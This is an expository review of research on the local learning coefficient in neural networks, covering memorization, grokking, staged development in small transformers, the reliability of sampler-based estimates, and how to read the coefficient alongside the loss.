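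- **Matching pairs** include brackets and quotation marks, as well as pairs of words such as "neither … nor".
- **Phrases with gaps** include "prevent … from" and "accused … of".
- **Unbroken phrases** include "Associated Press" and "plenty of room".

Two heads were induction heads, two were previous-token heads, and one relied almost entirely on the current token. The other eleven predicted phrases or matching pairs. One second-layer head specialized in brackets and quotation marks, which made up 98% of its most affected tokens.

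In the second layer, the heads that had memorized many phrases ended training with the highest coefficients. The induction heads and the bracket-matching head, which follow short rules, had lower coefficients. Wang and colleagues also counted the different phrases and pairs among each head's most affected tokens, and this count correlated with the head's final coefficient.

The correlation involves at most eleven heads, and the count covers only the tokens that depend most on each head. A bracket-matching head gets a low count almost automatically, because there are few kinds of bracket. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. Still, we would expect this result from the theory, since a long list of phrases takes more bits to specify than a short rule.

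The short rules apply to far more inputs than any one memorized phrase. An induction head can continue any repeating sequence, even a random one, whereas memorizing "Associated Press" helps only with that phrase. The bracket-matching head works on sentences whose words the model has never seen together. When Wang and colleagues removed its contribution, the model's loss on artificial sentences with parentheses rose sharply. So if "learned more" means being able to work out more, premise (2) ranks these heads in the wrong order.

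The value of a high coefficient depends on the task. Learning phrases is useful too. The average loss fell three times as much during LM2, when the model learned common sequences, as it did during LM4. For a task such as completing news reports, the heads with the highest coefficients may well be the most valuable.

A head's coefficient might even rise without the model as a whole gaining any ability. At step 8,500, a first-layer head handled the prediction of "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head had taken over this prediction. A researcher who looked only at the second-layer head would see it learn a phrase that the model could already predict.

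### Memorizing answers that follow no rule

Ordinary text mixes things to memorize with rules to learn. Random data has no rules, so everything a network learns from it is memorization. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data to measure how much a language model can store. They trained transformers on strings of independently chosen random tokens, so they knew exactly how much information each dataset contained. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the dataset with the trained model's help. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorized.

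As the datasets grew, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One transformer with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits (about 3 megabytes) with 16-bit weights and 27.1 million bits with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 8%.

A transformer at this limit holds as much information about its training data as its weights can store. By premise (2), it has learned as much as a network of its size can learn. Yet it can't predict the next token of a new random string better than chance, because no model can.

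The limit depends on what the model stores and how often that information appears in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares the 3.6-bit figure with Allen-Zhu and Li's results for facts. They found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized details of particular documents until their capacity was full. With still more data, they memorized less of this detail and began to learn patterns that carry over to new text. A model can therefore hold less information specific to its training data while getting better at predicting text it has never seen.

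Morris and colleagues didn't estimate λ, and their bits per parameter can't be converted into it. *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, a hackathon project from October 2023, estimates it directly. Panickssery and Vaintrob trained some networks on modular addition (clock arithmetic with p hours) and others of the same design on a random operation, which assigns each pair of numbers an arbitrary answer that, as in addition, doesn't depend on their order. The networks trained on addition learned a rule that works for pairs outside the training data. The others could only memorize their training pairs and guess at new ones.

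The memorizing networks had a higher λ than the addition networks. Their estimates grew roughly with the square of p, while those for the addition networks grew in proportion to p. Up to p = 25, the estimate for a memorizing network was almost exactly the number of answers it had memorized, apart from a constant offset.

For larger p, the memorizing networks no longer reached a loss close to zero, and their λ estimates fitted the square law less well. The estimates still stayed clearly above those for addition. The two kinds of network also learned from different data, so this isn't a comparison on one task. But the results show that a network can reach a high λ by storing answers that are useless for any other question.

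Each of the addition networks had learned several separate circuits for the same sum. For the largest p, the number of circuits varied from 4 to 7 between runs, but the estimates of λ were within about 10% of each other. λ is therefore not a count of the mechanisms inside a network, just as it is not a count of the network's abilities.

A high λ isn't a reliable sign of memorization either, at least between architectures. Lakkapragada's *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* briefly reports an experiment on fitting sine waves, in which a wide neural network memorized the data and a simple regression on sine and cosine functions generalized. The network had the lower λ, which Lakkapragada attributes to its many degenerate directions.

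### A general solution replaced by a specialized one

Memorization can also displace an ability that a network has already acquired. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this in transformers with 2.65 million parameters. As in the problems given to Hoogland and colleagues' small regression transformer, a hidden linear rule related inputs to outputs. Each rule consisted of eight numbers, and each series contained 16 noisy examples.

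In each training run, the hidden rules came from a fixed list. Carroll and colleagues varied the length of the list from a single rule to 32,768, and also trained one transformer with a new random rule for every series. There are two good ways to solve such problems:

- **The general solution** is ridge regression. It finds the rule that best fits the examples so far, with a penalty on large numbers that keeps it from fitting the noise. It works for rules that are not on the list.
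- **The specialized solution** assumes that the hidden rule is on the list. It averages the listed rules and gives more weight to those that fit the examples well.

The weight of a listed rule is proportional to e^(−E/(2σ²)), where E is the sum of its squared errors so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 0.125, as in the experiment, a rule whose E is 1 higher than another's gets about 1/55 of the other's weight, so a few examples are often enough to pick out the right rule from a short list. The general solution has to estimate eight unknown numbers from the examples, so it does worse at the start of a series. For rules on the list, no method has a lower expected error than the specialized solution. For other rules, the specialized solution does worse than the general one because it still matches them to the list.

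What the transformers learned depended on the length of the list:

| Rules on the list | Course of training | Final λ compared with that of the general solution |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to the specialized solution | Lower |
| 16 to 128 | Towards the general solution first, then to the specialized one | Higher over most of this range |
| 362 or more | To the general solution, with no later switch | Approaches the same value as the list grows |

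In the middle group, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of the general solution and then rose again. It was lowest at step 9,200 of 150,000 with 64 rules on the list, and at step 14,700 with 128. In both cases, at least 90% of training came after the transformer had handled new rules best, and during that time it got better at the rules on its list.

The free energy describes this trade-off between the general solution, which is simpler, and the specialized solution, which is more accurate on the training data. As the list grows, the specialized solution's λ rises because there is more to store, and its advantage in accuracy shrinks. The theory also implies that the specialized solution should eventually be favored for a list of any length, but in the experiment, the transformers with long lists never switched to it. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including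 too little training and too small a network, but reach no conclusion.

The comparison of coefficients is weakened by being between transformers from separate runs. Carroll and colleagues took the λ of the general solution from the transformer that saw a new rule every time. They also estimated λ throughout each run. For some of the shorter lists in the middle group, λ jumped around when the loss on new rules was lowest, as we would expect if a simple solution were giving way to a complex one. For the longer lists, the jump was weak or absent. In all the runs, λ also declined late in training, which could have hidden the switch. The estimates at the final checkpoints for short lists are also less certain, because the sampling hadn't fully settled.

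If the separate runs are a fair guide, the middle group contradicts statement (4), that the more complex of two models is the more capable. With 64 rules, the specialized transformer would have the higher λ and would be better at those rules, but worse at any rule it hadn't trained on. With very few rules, the specialized solution has the lower λ, but it is still better at the rules it trained on and worse at others. Someone who knew only which of the two transformers had the higher λ could not tell which to use for new rules.

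### Coefficients and harder tasks

A more modest claim is that, among networks that have each learned their own task, those with harder tasks have a higher λ. Lakkapragada tested this in December 2025 with three families of small models, all trained until the loss stopped improving.

The models in the first family were polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000, fitted to 500 data points. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 adjustable numbers, and the model is regular, so λ should be (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, and lowest when the inputs covered the narrowest range. Lakkapragada explains this by saying that different polynomials can coincide on a limited range of inputs, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, however short.

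The estimator more likely misses directions in which the loss is nearly flat. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ is never larger than a millionth, so changing the number in front of it hardly affects the predictions. That number still adds 1/2 to the true λ, but almost nothing to the estimate. For degrees of 500 and above, 500 data points are also too few to determine the polynomial. The experiment shows that an estimate can be far from the true value even in a simple model where the true value is known from theory.

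The second family was the linear networks described earlier, for which theory gives λ = 100r − r²/2. Here the difficulty is r, the rank of the matrix the network has to learn. The estimates followed a curve of the same shape, with both terms about 13% or 14% smaller than predicted.

The third family consisted of autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input had 100 numbers, but these depended on only r underlying ones, and the network compressed them to r numbers. The estimated λ rose almost linearly with r (R² = 0.998). No theory predicts this. But r also sets the width of the network's narrowest layer, so the networks for harder tasks had more weights. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the rise came from the task and how much from the larger network.

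These results support the modest claim within each family, but they don't support ranking the networks by ability, because each network learned only its own task. A network that has learned a rank 90 matrix is no better at reproducing a particular rank 10 matrix than the network trained on that rank 10 matrix. The size of a difference in λ is also hard to interpret. Under the formula for the linear networks, λ rises by 89.5 from rank 10 to rank 11, but by only 9.5 from rank 90 to rank 91.

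## When the coefficient falls while performance improves

In several training runs, the local learning coefficient, λ, fell while the network got better at the task it was training on. A model therefore does not always become less capable when its complexity, as measured by λ, falls. On unfamiliar inputs, some of these networks got worse, some stayed about the same and some improved.

### A regression model that became simpler

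In the small regression transformer, which predicts outputs from earlier examples, λ fell during two long stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the paper, reports the changes stage by stage.

If the hidden rule in a series of examples is (2, −1), the input (3, 4) gives 2·3 − 1·4 = 2, plus random noise. The researchers drew a new rule for every series, so the network had to work out each rule from the examples and could not rely on a memorized list.

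| Stage | Training steps | What changed | Change in loss | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Began to get worse on unusually large inputs | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Continued to get worse on unusually large inputs | −0.05 | −44.1 |
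| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found | −0.029 | +3.56 |

In LR1, the best guess is zero for every input because the numbers in the rules average zero. λ rose by 170 over LR1 and LR2. It then fell by a third of that amount over LR3 and LR4, while the loss on new series fell by a further 0.12.

The larger fall, in LR4, is clearly not noise. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated their estimates with different random numbers, the average standard deviation was 4.2. If the errors are independent, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 6. The fall in LR4 is seven times that, and the fall in LR3 is twice that. The fall in LR3 would be doubtful on its own, but the same five stages appeared in all five runs from different starting points. The rise of 3.56 in LR5 could easily be noise.

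Layer normalization may explain part of the fall. This operation rescales the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, then multiplies each number by its own learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights in the last normalization step went to zero, as did many of the weights that turn the list into a prediction. The network ended up computing its prediction from only a few of the numbers in the list.

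This makes other weights redundant. Suppose that 50 weights in the last layer determine one number on the list. As long as the prediction depends on that number, the loss can constrain all 50 weights, which adds up to 25 to λ. Once the normalization weight and the prediction weight for that number are both zero, the 50 weights can change with almost no effect. The loss then behaves like w₁²·w₂², where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights that went to zero, and this adds only 1/2 to λ. (The 50 weights still have a slight effect through the rescaling, which depends on the whole list, so the estimate may fall by more than λ itself.)

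Hoogland and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and other changes could also have lowered λ. Near the end of LR2, the embeddings, which turn the inputs into lists of numbers, had begun to use fewer dimensions, and several attention heads had begun to attend to the same positions whatever the input. The experiments don't separate the effects of these changes.

A flatter loss valley doesn't explain the fall in λ. The researchers found that the total curvature of the loss and its largest single curvature both began to rise at about step 120,000, just before the larger fall.

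While the network improved on typical series, it got worse on series with unusually large inputs, those with more than three times the usual variance. Such series are rare in training, so errors on them barely affect the average loss. Interpreting the fall in λ as a loss of ability would have been correct only for these large inputs. The normalization weights collapsed in the same stages, but nobody has shown that this caused the errors.

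If the coefficient fell while the loss stayed the same, the free energy would also fall. But Hoogland and colleagues consider it an open problem to fully explain the stages in which the coefficient falls, including the language model's stage LM3.

### Two attention heads that divided the numbers between them

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a similar fall in a network small enough for them to see what each part was doing. The network is a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that sorts lists of ten different whole numbers from 0 to 50. Its input is the unsorted list, a separator and the part of the sorted list written so far. With a list of three, the input might be 8, 3, 5, the separator and 3, and the network would have to predict 5.

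Each head attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than the latest number in the sorted part, then raises the probability of the numbers it attends to. If the latest number is 10 and the list contains 12 and 15, the heads should attend more to 12 than to 15.

The network learned to sort within the first few hundred steps, while λ rose steeply. For a time, both heads handled overlapping sets of numbers, and neither the loss nor λ changed much. The heads then divided the numbers between them, each handling several separate ranges. The loss on new lists of the same kind fell again, and λ fell moderately before levelling off. The loss on lists of closely spaced numbers, which random sampling rarely produces, did not fall.

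Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the benefit of dividing the numbers among heads to a steeper drop in each head's attention from one number to the next. In their simplified account, the difference in attention between 12 and 15 is the slope of this drop times the gap of 3. A head that covers a short range can have a steeper slope without larger weights, because its attention has to drop over a shorter distance. Among networks trained on lists with different spacing, the slope times the average gap stayed close to 0.5, even though the average gap varied from about 2 to 18. Networks trained on closer numbers got their steeper slopes by using shorter ranges.

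This explains why the loss fell, but not why λ did. Evidence linking λ to the division of numbers between the heads comes from other training runs. In a network with only one head, which can't divide the numbers, λ fell only slightly. In another run, the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring numbers in the training answers. The two heads didn't divide the numbers between them, and λ didn't fall at all.

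Weight decay was another possible cause, because it shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step and so might simplify a network by itself. But λ also fell sharply in a run without weight decay, between steps 1,985 and 10,066. The heads again divided the numbers, though less cleanly. This network reached the lowest loss of any in the study and did better than the original network on closely spaced lists.

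Further variations show how loosely λ is connected to performance on other kinds of lists:

| Network | λ | Loss on lists like the training data | Loss on lists with different spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Falls moderately | Falls | Does not fall |
| Trained on closely spaced numbers | Falls further | Falls | Rises |
| Without layer normalization | Falls | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |
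| With three heads, when the third changes its role | No matching change | No matching change | Falls |

The network in the second row trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2, compared with 4.7 for the original. One of its heads covered fewer numbers as λ fell. When λ reached its minimum, this head began to lower the probability of the numbers it attended to, while the other head copied numbers from the whole range. Replacing the first head's output with its average did not affect accuracy and raised the loss only slightly, so the other head was doing nearly all the sorting. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the network had found a simpler solution that was more specialized in closely spaced numbers. They used different sampling settings for this network, so it is uncertain how much further λ really fell.

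The network without layer normalization shows that a simple network can also perform poorly. Early in training, the matrices that control its attention heads lost much of their rank, another measure of complexity, while the network got only 20% of its answers right. λ fell only later, as the loss dropped on both kinds of list.

In the network with three heads, performance on closely spaced lists improved when the third head started to lower probabilities instead of raising them. Neither λ nor the loss on ordinary lists reflected this change. The researchers always estimated λ on lists like those in training, so a change that affects only rarer lists can barely change the estimate.

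These results come from a toy model, and Urdshals and Urdshals tried only three random seeds for the original version. The number of ranges varied slightly between seeds, but the other findings held.

### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy, so a network that groks has clearly become better at handling new examples. Cullen and colleagues measured λ during grokking in 100 networks that learned to add modulo 53. The networks had 1,024 hidden units each and differed only in their random seeds.

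There are 53 × 53 = 2,809 pairs of numbers to add. In the standard set-up, a network trains on 40% of them and is tested on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs rose to nearly 100% almost at once, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for a long time. During this delay, λ rose to a peak. It then fell as test accuracy climbed, and kept falling for a while after test accuracy had levelled off.

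The curve of λ closely resembled the test loss curve, even though the researchers estimated λ from the training pairs alone. They found the same pattern with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. They note that Panickssery and Vaintrob reported similar results in 2023. The higher estimates for networks that memorized a random operation also fit this pattern.

The height of the peak is also a poor guide to how good the network will become. Cullen and colleagues measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Higher learning rates were associated with lower peaks in λ and less severe grokking. Among networks that all learned to add, those with higher peaks therefore tended to spend longer memorizing.

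The fall is hard to interpret because the estimates depend heavily on the sampler. When the researchers changed only how strongly the sampler pulls the samples towards the trained weights, the estimate for the same network varied by orders of magnitude. They kept the settings fixed for each comparison, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

Steepness still affects the estimate even when the settings are fixed, though. The total curvature also fell during the jump in test accuracy, so some of the fall in the estimate may reflect a flatter valley rather than a lower λ. A general flattening can't explain why the estimate kept falling later, when the total curvature was rising, but many directions could still have become flatter while a few became much steeper.

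### What the formulas predict for grokking

Cullen and colleagues also derived a formula for λ in a network that has memorized its training pairs. One might expect it to give a higher value than their formula for the end of training, but with the numbers from this experiment it gives a lower one. For p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units:

| Solution | Formula | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower limit | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
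| Memorizing, upper limit | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Late solution, all units distinct | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The late value is about three times the upper limit for memorizing. This ratio is (3p − 1)/p, so changing the width doesn't help.

The memorizing formula assumes that the weights into the hidden units stay at their random starting values and that training changes only the outgoing weights. Each unit has p outgoing weights and adds p/2 to λ, unless a combination of other units' outputs reproduces its own. The two limits allow for uncertainty about how many units are independent in this sense.

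In this network, each hidden unit squares the sum of two weights, one for each number in the pair. By adding and subtracting such squares, we can produce any list of 2,809 values, one for each pair. Randomly chosen units are therefore independent as long as there are no more than 2,809 of them. The network has 1,024 units, so all of them count, and the upper limit of 27,136 is the right value under the formula's assumptions.

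The late solution could still have a lower λ if many of its units were copies of each other or unused. For such cases, Cullen and colleagues replace K in the late formula with the number of distinct units in use. Each distinct unit adds 79, so λ is just below the upper limit for memorizing with 343 units (27,097) and just above it with 344 (27,176). λ would fall below the lower limit only if the network used at most 35 distinct units. The growth of λ in proportion to width doesn't rule this out, because networks of every width might use the same fraction of their units.

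The two formulas also differ in that the late formula includes the weights into the hidden units, while the memorizing formula treats them as fixed. A memorizing network whose weights can all change could have a higher λ than 27,136.

Moreover, the late value of 80,896 can't be right for a network this wide. It implies that the loss rises in 161,792 independent directions, but the network's outputs on all 2,809 pairs consist of only 148,877 numbers, one for each of the 53 possible answers to each pair. Counting directions in this way can't give a λ above half that number, or about 74,400. For an estimate based on 40% of the pairs, the limit is about 29,800. Memorizing and generalizing solutions could both be close to that limit.

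The formulas therefore do not determine whether λ should rise or fall during grokking. The evidence that it falls comes from the measured curves, which are consistent across many seeds and settings, and from the networks that memorized a random operation.

### Other measures of complexity

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reviews earlier work that found several other measures of complexity also fall around the time of grokking. DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity by how well they could compress a network's weights, and found that it rose while the network memorized and fell when it generalized.

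Two other groups measured intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a cloud of points spreads out. Points on a curled sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2, although the sheet occupies three-dimensional space. Tang and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of small neighbourhoods within a network's embeddings, and found that this local dimension fell as the network generalized. Brown and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of the outputs of a network's last layer. It rose briefly when the network began to generalize, then fell below its earlier level.

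These measures describe how a network represents its inputs, while λ describes how freely its weights can change. Their agreement with λ makes it more plausible that networks become simpler during grokking, but it doesn't confirm the estimates of λ. A network could represent its inputs in fewer dimensions even if its weights still had to be set just as precisely.

The timing also differs from one measure to another. Yunis and colleagues reported that weight matrices became simpler when the test loss dropped. Sivasankar measured how well the parts of a network synchronize on the wave patterns it uses for addition, and found that, on average, they synchronized about 1,700 steps before grokking. Truong found that embeddings kept getting simpler for more than 10,000 steps after grokking.

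### Why the moment of measurement matters

Truong warns against measuring a network's complexity at the moment of grokking and treating the result as final. He bases this warning on measurements of the embedding's effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the embedding varies. The effective rank is 10 if ten directions share the variation equally, but about 1.4 if one direction has 90% of the variation and another has 10%.

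The main experiments used small networks that learned to add or multiply modulo 59. Truong trained them for 200,000 steps and defined grokking as the point where test accuracy first reached 90%. At that point, the effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that learned addition fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. The effective rank stopped falling a median of 18,000 steps after grokking for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as grokking itself had taken.

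A measurement at the moment of grokking could also hide large differences between networks. Truong held the overall size of the weights at a different level in each group of networks. Two groups had almost the same effective rank at grokking but ended far apart:

| Size of the weights, relative to a reference level | Effective rank at grokking | Final effective rank | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
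| 1.00 | 46 | 42 | About 99% |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 | 100% |

The final ranks differ by a factor of 3.5, but the accuracies differ by only about one percentage point. So even the final value of a complexity measure can be a poor guide to how much better one network performs than another.

The architecture affects how much of the simplification happens before grokking. In a transformer without layer normalization, 87% of the fall in effective rank came before grokking. When Truong added layer normalization and changed nothing else, only 25% did. This comparison used few seeds and shorter runs, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

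Waiting for the curve to level off doesn't always give the final value either. In some networks with weak weight decay, the effective rank stayed at about 22 for a while after grokking and then fell to about 4.

Truong did not estimate λ, but the same caution applies to it. In Cullen and colleagues' networks, λ kept falling after test accuracy stopped improving, so the size of the fall depends on which checkpoints one compares. Between two checkpoints, λ can fall as a model becomes more capable, narrower in what it can do, or both, and late in training it may fall with no change in accuracy.

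## What a change in the coefficient can tell an observer about capability

An observer can learn more from a change in the local learning coefficient, λ, by also checking how the loss changed over the same stretch of training. The two curves together narrow down what may have happened, but the observer still has to test the model's behaviour to find out what it can do.

### Reading the coefficient alongside the loss

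The table below applies to two checkpoints of one training run, when the observer has estimated λ on the same data with the same sampler settings. "Level" means any change is too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated measurements. "Loss" means the loss on new data of the same kind as the training data.

| Loss | λ | What the observer can conclude | Test that would decide the rest |
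|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The model predicts typical data better, and fewer nearby weight settings do as well | Score each task of interest separately, on new examples |
| Falls | Level | The model predicts typical data better at about the same complexity | Check whether its answers changed or only its confidence in them |
| Falls | Falls | The model predicts typical data better with a simpler solution | Try inputs that are rare in the training data |
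| Level | Rises | The weights have less freedom, with no average gain | Test rare skills, look for memorized examples, and repeat the estimate with other settings |
| Level | Level | The curves give no evidence of a change | Repeat all the earlier tests |
| Level | Falls | The model has a simpler solution that fits typical data about equally well | Try inputs on which the old and new solutions might disagree |

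A falling loss with a rising λ comes closest to the usual picture of learning. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the loss fell in all three stages in which λ rose and the model gained an ability. The loss also fell and λ rose in the last stage, but their tests found no new ability there.

If λ falls while the loss stays level, the model may behave as before on typical data but differently elsewhere. For example, a transformer that switched from matching parentheses to merely counting them would keep the same training loss but start to accept strings such as ))((. Barez and colleagues note that λ can reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training losses, but it can't show which of those models gives the right answer on unfamiliar inputs.

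How an observer reads a change in λ also depends on which loss they track. During grokking, the training loss is already close to zero when λ falls. An observer who plotted only λ and the training loss would see the solution get simpler without improving, even though the loss on new data was falling sharply. The table leaves out cases where the loss on new data rises. Such a rise is direct evidence that the model predicts typical data less well, however λ changes.

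### An invented training run

Suppose a small language model trains on news articles and some computer code. Repeated estimates of λ at one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 4, so the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 6. The observer treats any change in λ smaller than 12 as level. The last four columns give the model's accuracy on four tests:

| Step | Loss | λ | Common phrases | Copying new names | Copying names in capitals | Nested brackets |
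|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.20 | 30 | 15% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 3.90 | 80 | 70% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.70 | 83 | 71% | 60% | 55% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 3.60 | 61 | 74% | 62% | 30% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 3.60 | 63 | 74% | 62% | 30% | 88% |
| 40,000 | 3.60 | 79 | 74% | 62% | 30% | 88% |

By step 5,000 the loss has fallen and λ has risen by 50. The observer can conclude that the model has learned a lot about typical text, but needs the tests to see that it mostly learned common phrases. By step 10,000 the model has learned to copy a new name from earlier in the text, but λ has stayed level, perhaps because another part of the model became simpler at the same time.

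Between steps 10,000 and 20,000, both the loss and λ fall. The model improves slightly on phrases and ordinary names but gets much worse at names in capitals, which are rare in its training data, so someone who tested it only on typical text would miss this drop in performance.

The model then learns to close nested brackets, and neither curve moves. This ability affects only one token in 10,000, too few to show in the average loss, and the estimate of λ can miss it for the same reason. Suppose the ability depends on 100 weights that previously had no effect on the loss, and each now has a curvature of 100 in the loss on those bracket tokens. In the average loss, each weight's curvature is only 0.01. With the sampler settings of Cullen and colleagues, under which a curvature of 1/6 counts as half a parameter, each weight adds about 0.028 to the estimate. All 100 add 2.8, which is well within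 the noise. But the true λ rises by 50, because it doesn't depend on the size of these curvatures.

Between training steps 30,000 and 40,000, the estimate of λ rises by 16 but no test score changes. When the observer repeats both estimates with a smaller sampler step size, the difference disappears, so the rise came from the sampler.

### What the estimate depends on

The estimator works well where researchers can check it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) found that its estimates closely matched theory in deep linear networks and a slower, more exact sampler in small nonlinear networks. But Furman and Lau drew the weights of each test network at random and used that same network to generate the correct answers, so the weights were exactly at a minimum. A large transformer generally doesn't reach a minimum in training, and nobody knows its true λ.

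There is also no proof that the samplers work on such losses. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing guarantees typically assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss grows with distance, often linear growth at most. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so even with two layers the slope can grow as the cube of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks with known values of λ, and the most accurate one adapts the step size for each weight. It is still not known why the samplers give useful local measurements.

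A remaining slope at the checkpoint can distort the estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case of a loss that is a straight slope of steepness g, with no curvature. Let h be the typical distance that the pull towards the checkpoint allows the samples. They drift downhill, and the usual estimate comes out as

−(nβ)² · h² · g².

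With nβ = 30, h = 0.1 and g = 0.5, this is −2.25, and doubling h makes it −9. An estimate from the middle of training could therefore fall because the slope became steeper, even if the model did not become simpler.

Ji and colleagues found more serious problems when they followed the sampler in Pythia-1B. They sampled the whole model and five of its components at four checkpoints, which gave 24 cases. With the settings from their first survey, the weights moved by a median of almost five times their typical size. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to an average of 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampler had destroyed almost all of the model's ability to predict closing brackets.

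With the settings of a standard software library, the samples still left the region in which the model's predictions stay nearly the same, and at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative. A pull strong enough to keep the samples inside that region overwhelmed the influence of the loss, so Ji and colleagues set the boundary themselves and discarded samples outside it.

These were short sampling runs on one model and one task, so they don't discredit every estimate for a large transformer, but they suggest checking how far the samples move before interpreting a curve. The loss was also very close to quadratic inside the region that Ji and colleagues allowed. Higher-order terms typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%, so the estimate was in practice a soft count of curved directions, and λ's theoretical advantage over the Hessian made almost no difference.

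Researchers usually choose sampler settings by trying several. Carroll and colleagues varied the step size on a few runs and checkpoints and looked for a range where it no longer affected the estimate. This is a sensible check, but an estimate that stays the same across step sizes can still be wrong.

An error can even reverse the direction of a curve. Cai tested a variant of the estimator that uses the variance of the loss across samples instead of its average. In five small networks that classify handwritten digits, the variant's estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Much of the variance was noise from evaluating each sample on small random batches of images, which accounted for 77.5% of the total at epoch 40. After Cai subtracted this noise, all five curves had a low point in the middle of training and then rose. The usual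 estimator is less vulnerable to this error because random differences between batches tend to cancel in an average.

Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations of their work are that their estimates are sensitive to settings and probably differ from the true values. The order of the estimates is more reliable than their size, as Wang and colleagues argue for attention heads.

### Which comparisons are safe

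The safest comparison is between checkpoints of one run, with the same data, loss function and sampler settings. Runs that differ only in their random seed are also reasonable to compare. In both cases, a clear difference in the estimates probably reflects a difference in complexity.

When two models have different architectures, a difference in λ may reflect only their sizes. In the modular addition networks, doubling the width doubled λ, although networks of every width learned the task. Changing the data can also change λ without changing the model. Wang and Murfet observed this in the 15 parentheses networks, whose weights they kept fixed.

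The coefficient also depends on the loss function. Suppose a model's error is proportional to the distance w from its best setting. Squaring the error gives a loss proportional to w² and λ = 1/2, while raising it to the fourth power gives a loss proportional to w⁴ and λ = 1/4 for the same model. Multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the true λ unchanged but can still change the estimate. For example, if a researcher multiplies the loss by 10, a direction that counted as half a parameter in the estimate counts as 10/11 of one.

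### A curve that moved without a transition

A 2026 forum post reports a test of whether λ tracks the formation of structure in a network. The test used a toy model of superposition, similar to the one Chen and colleagues studied, that compresses several features into two numbers. In the expected course of training, the network's effective rank stays near 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00.

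Only about a quarter of 20 training runs, identical except for their random seeds, showed this jump. When a clean jump did occur, λ was higher at that point than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But λ didn't mark the earlier moment, around step 700, when the features emerged.

The author then changed the sparsity, the proportion of features that are zero in a typical input. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features and no such transition occurred. Yet λ drifted about three times as much as it did at 0.7, the standard setting in these experiments.

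This is one author's post about a very small network, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in language models. The factor of three is also hard to interpret, because changing the sparsity changes the data, and the size of λ isn't comparable between datasets. The test does show that λ can change a lot without a new mechanism forming. It also shows why a single run is weak evidence, because someone who trained only one of the seeds with a clean jump would have seen the expected pattern and might have assumed it always holds.

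### Measuring the coefficient on chosen data

The data-refined coefficient is the closest thing to a task-specific measure. Researchers compute it on a chosen kind of data instead of the full training distribution. In the invented run, the 100 weights for nested brackets added 2.8 to the estimate on ordinary text, but they would add almost 50 to an estimate on bracket tokens alone.

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to the attention heads of the small language model. Its two induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, ended training with nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, and tested this by removing each head's contribution in turn. The predictions that worsened most without this head involved punctuation and special characters more often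 than those that worsened most without the other. The heads that predict common phrases had much lower coefficients on code than the induction heads.

Wang and colleagues also measured the heads' coefficients on text generated by a simpler, one-layer transformer. Early in training, these were close to the coefficients for ordinary text, but from about the third stage they fell relative to them. The researchers interpret this as the heads losing some of their information about simple phrases as they developed other functions. The ordinary coefficient combines such gains and losses in a single number.

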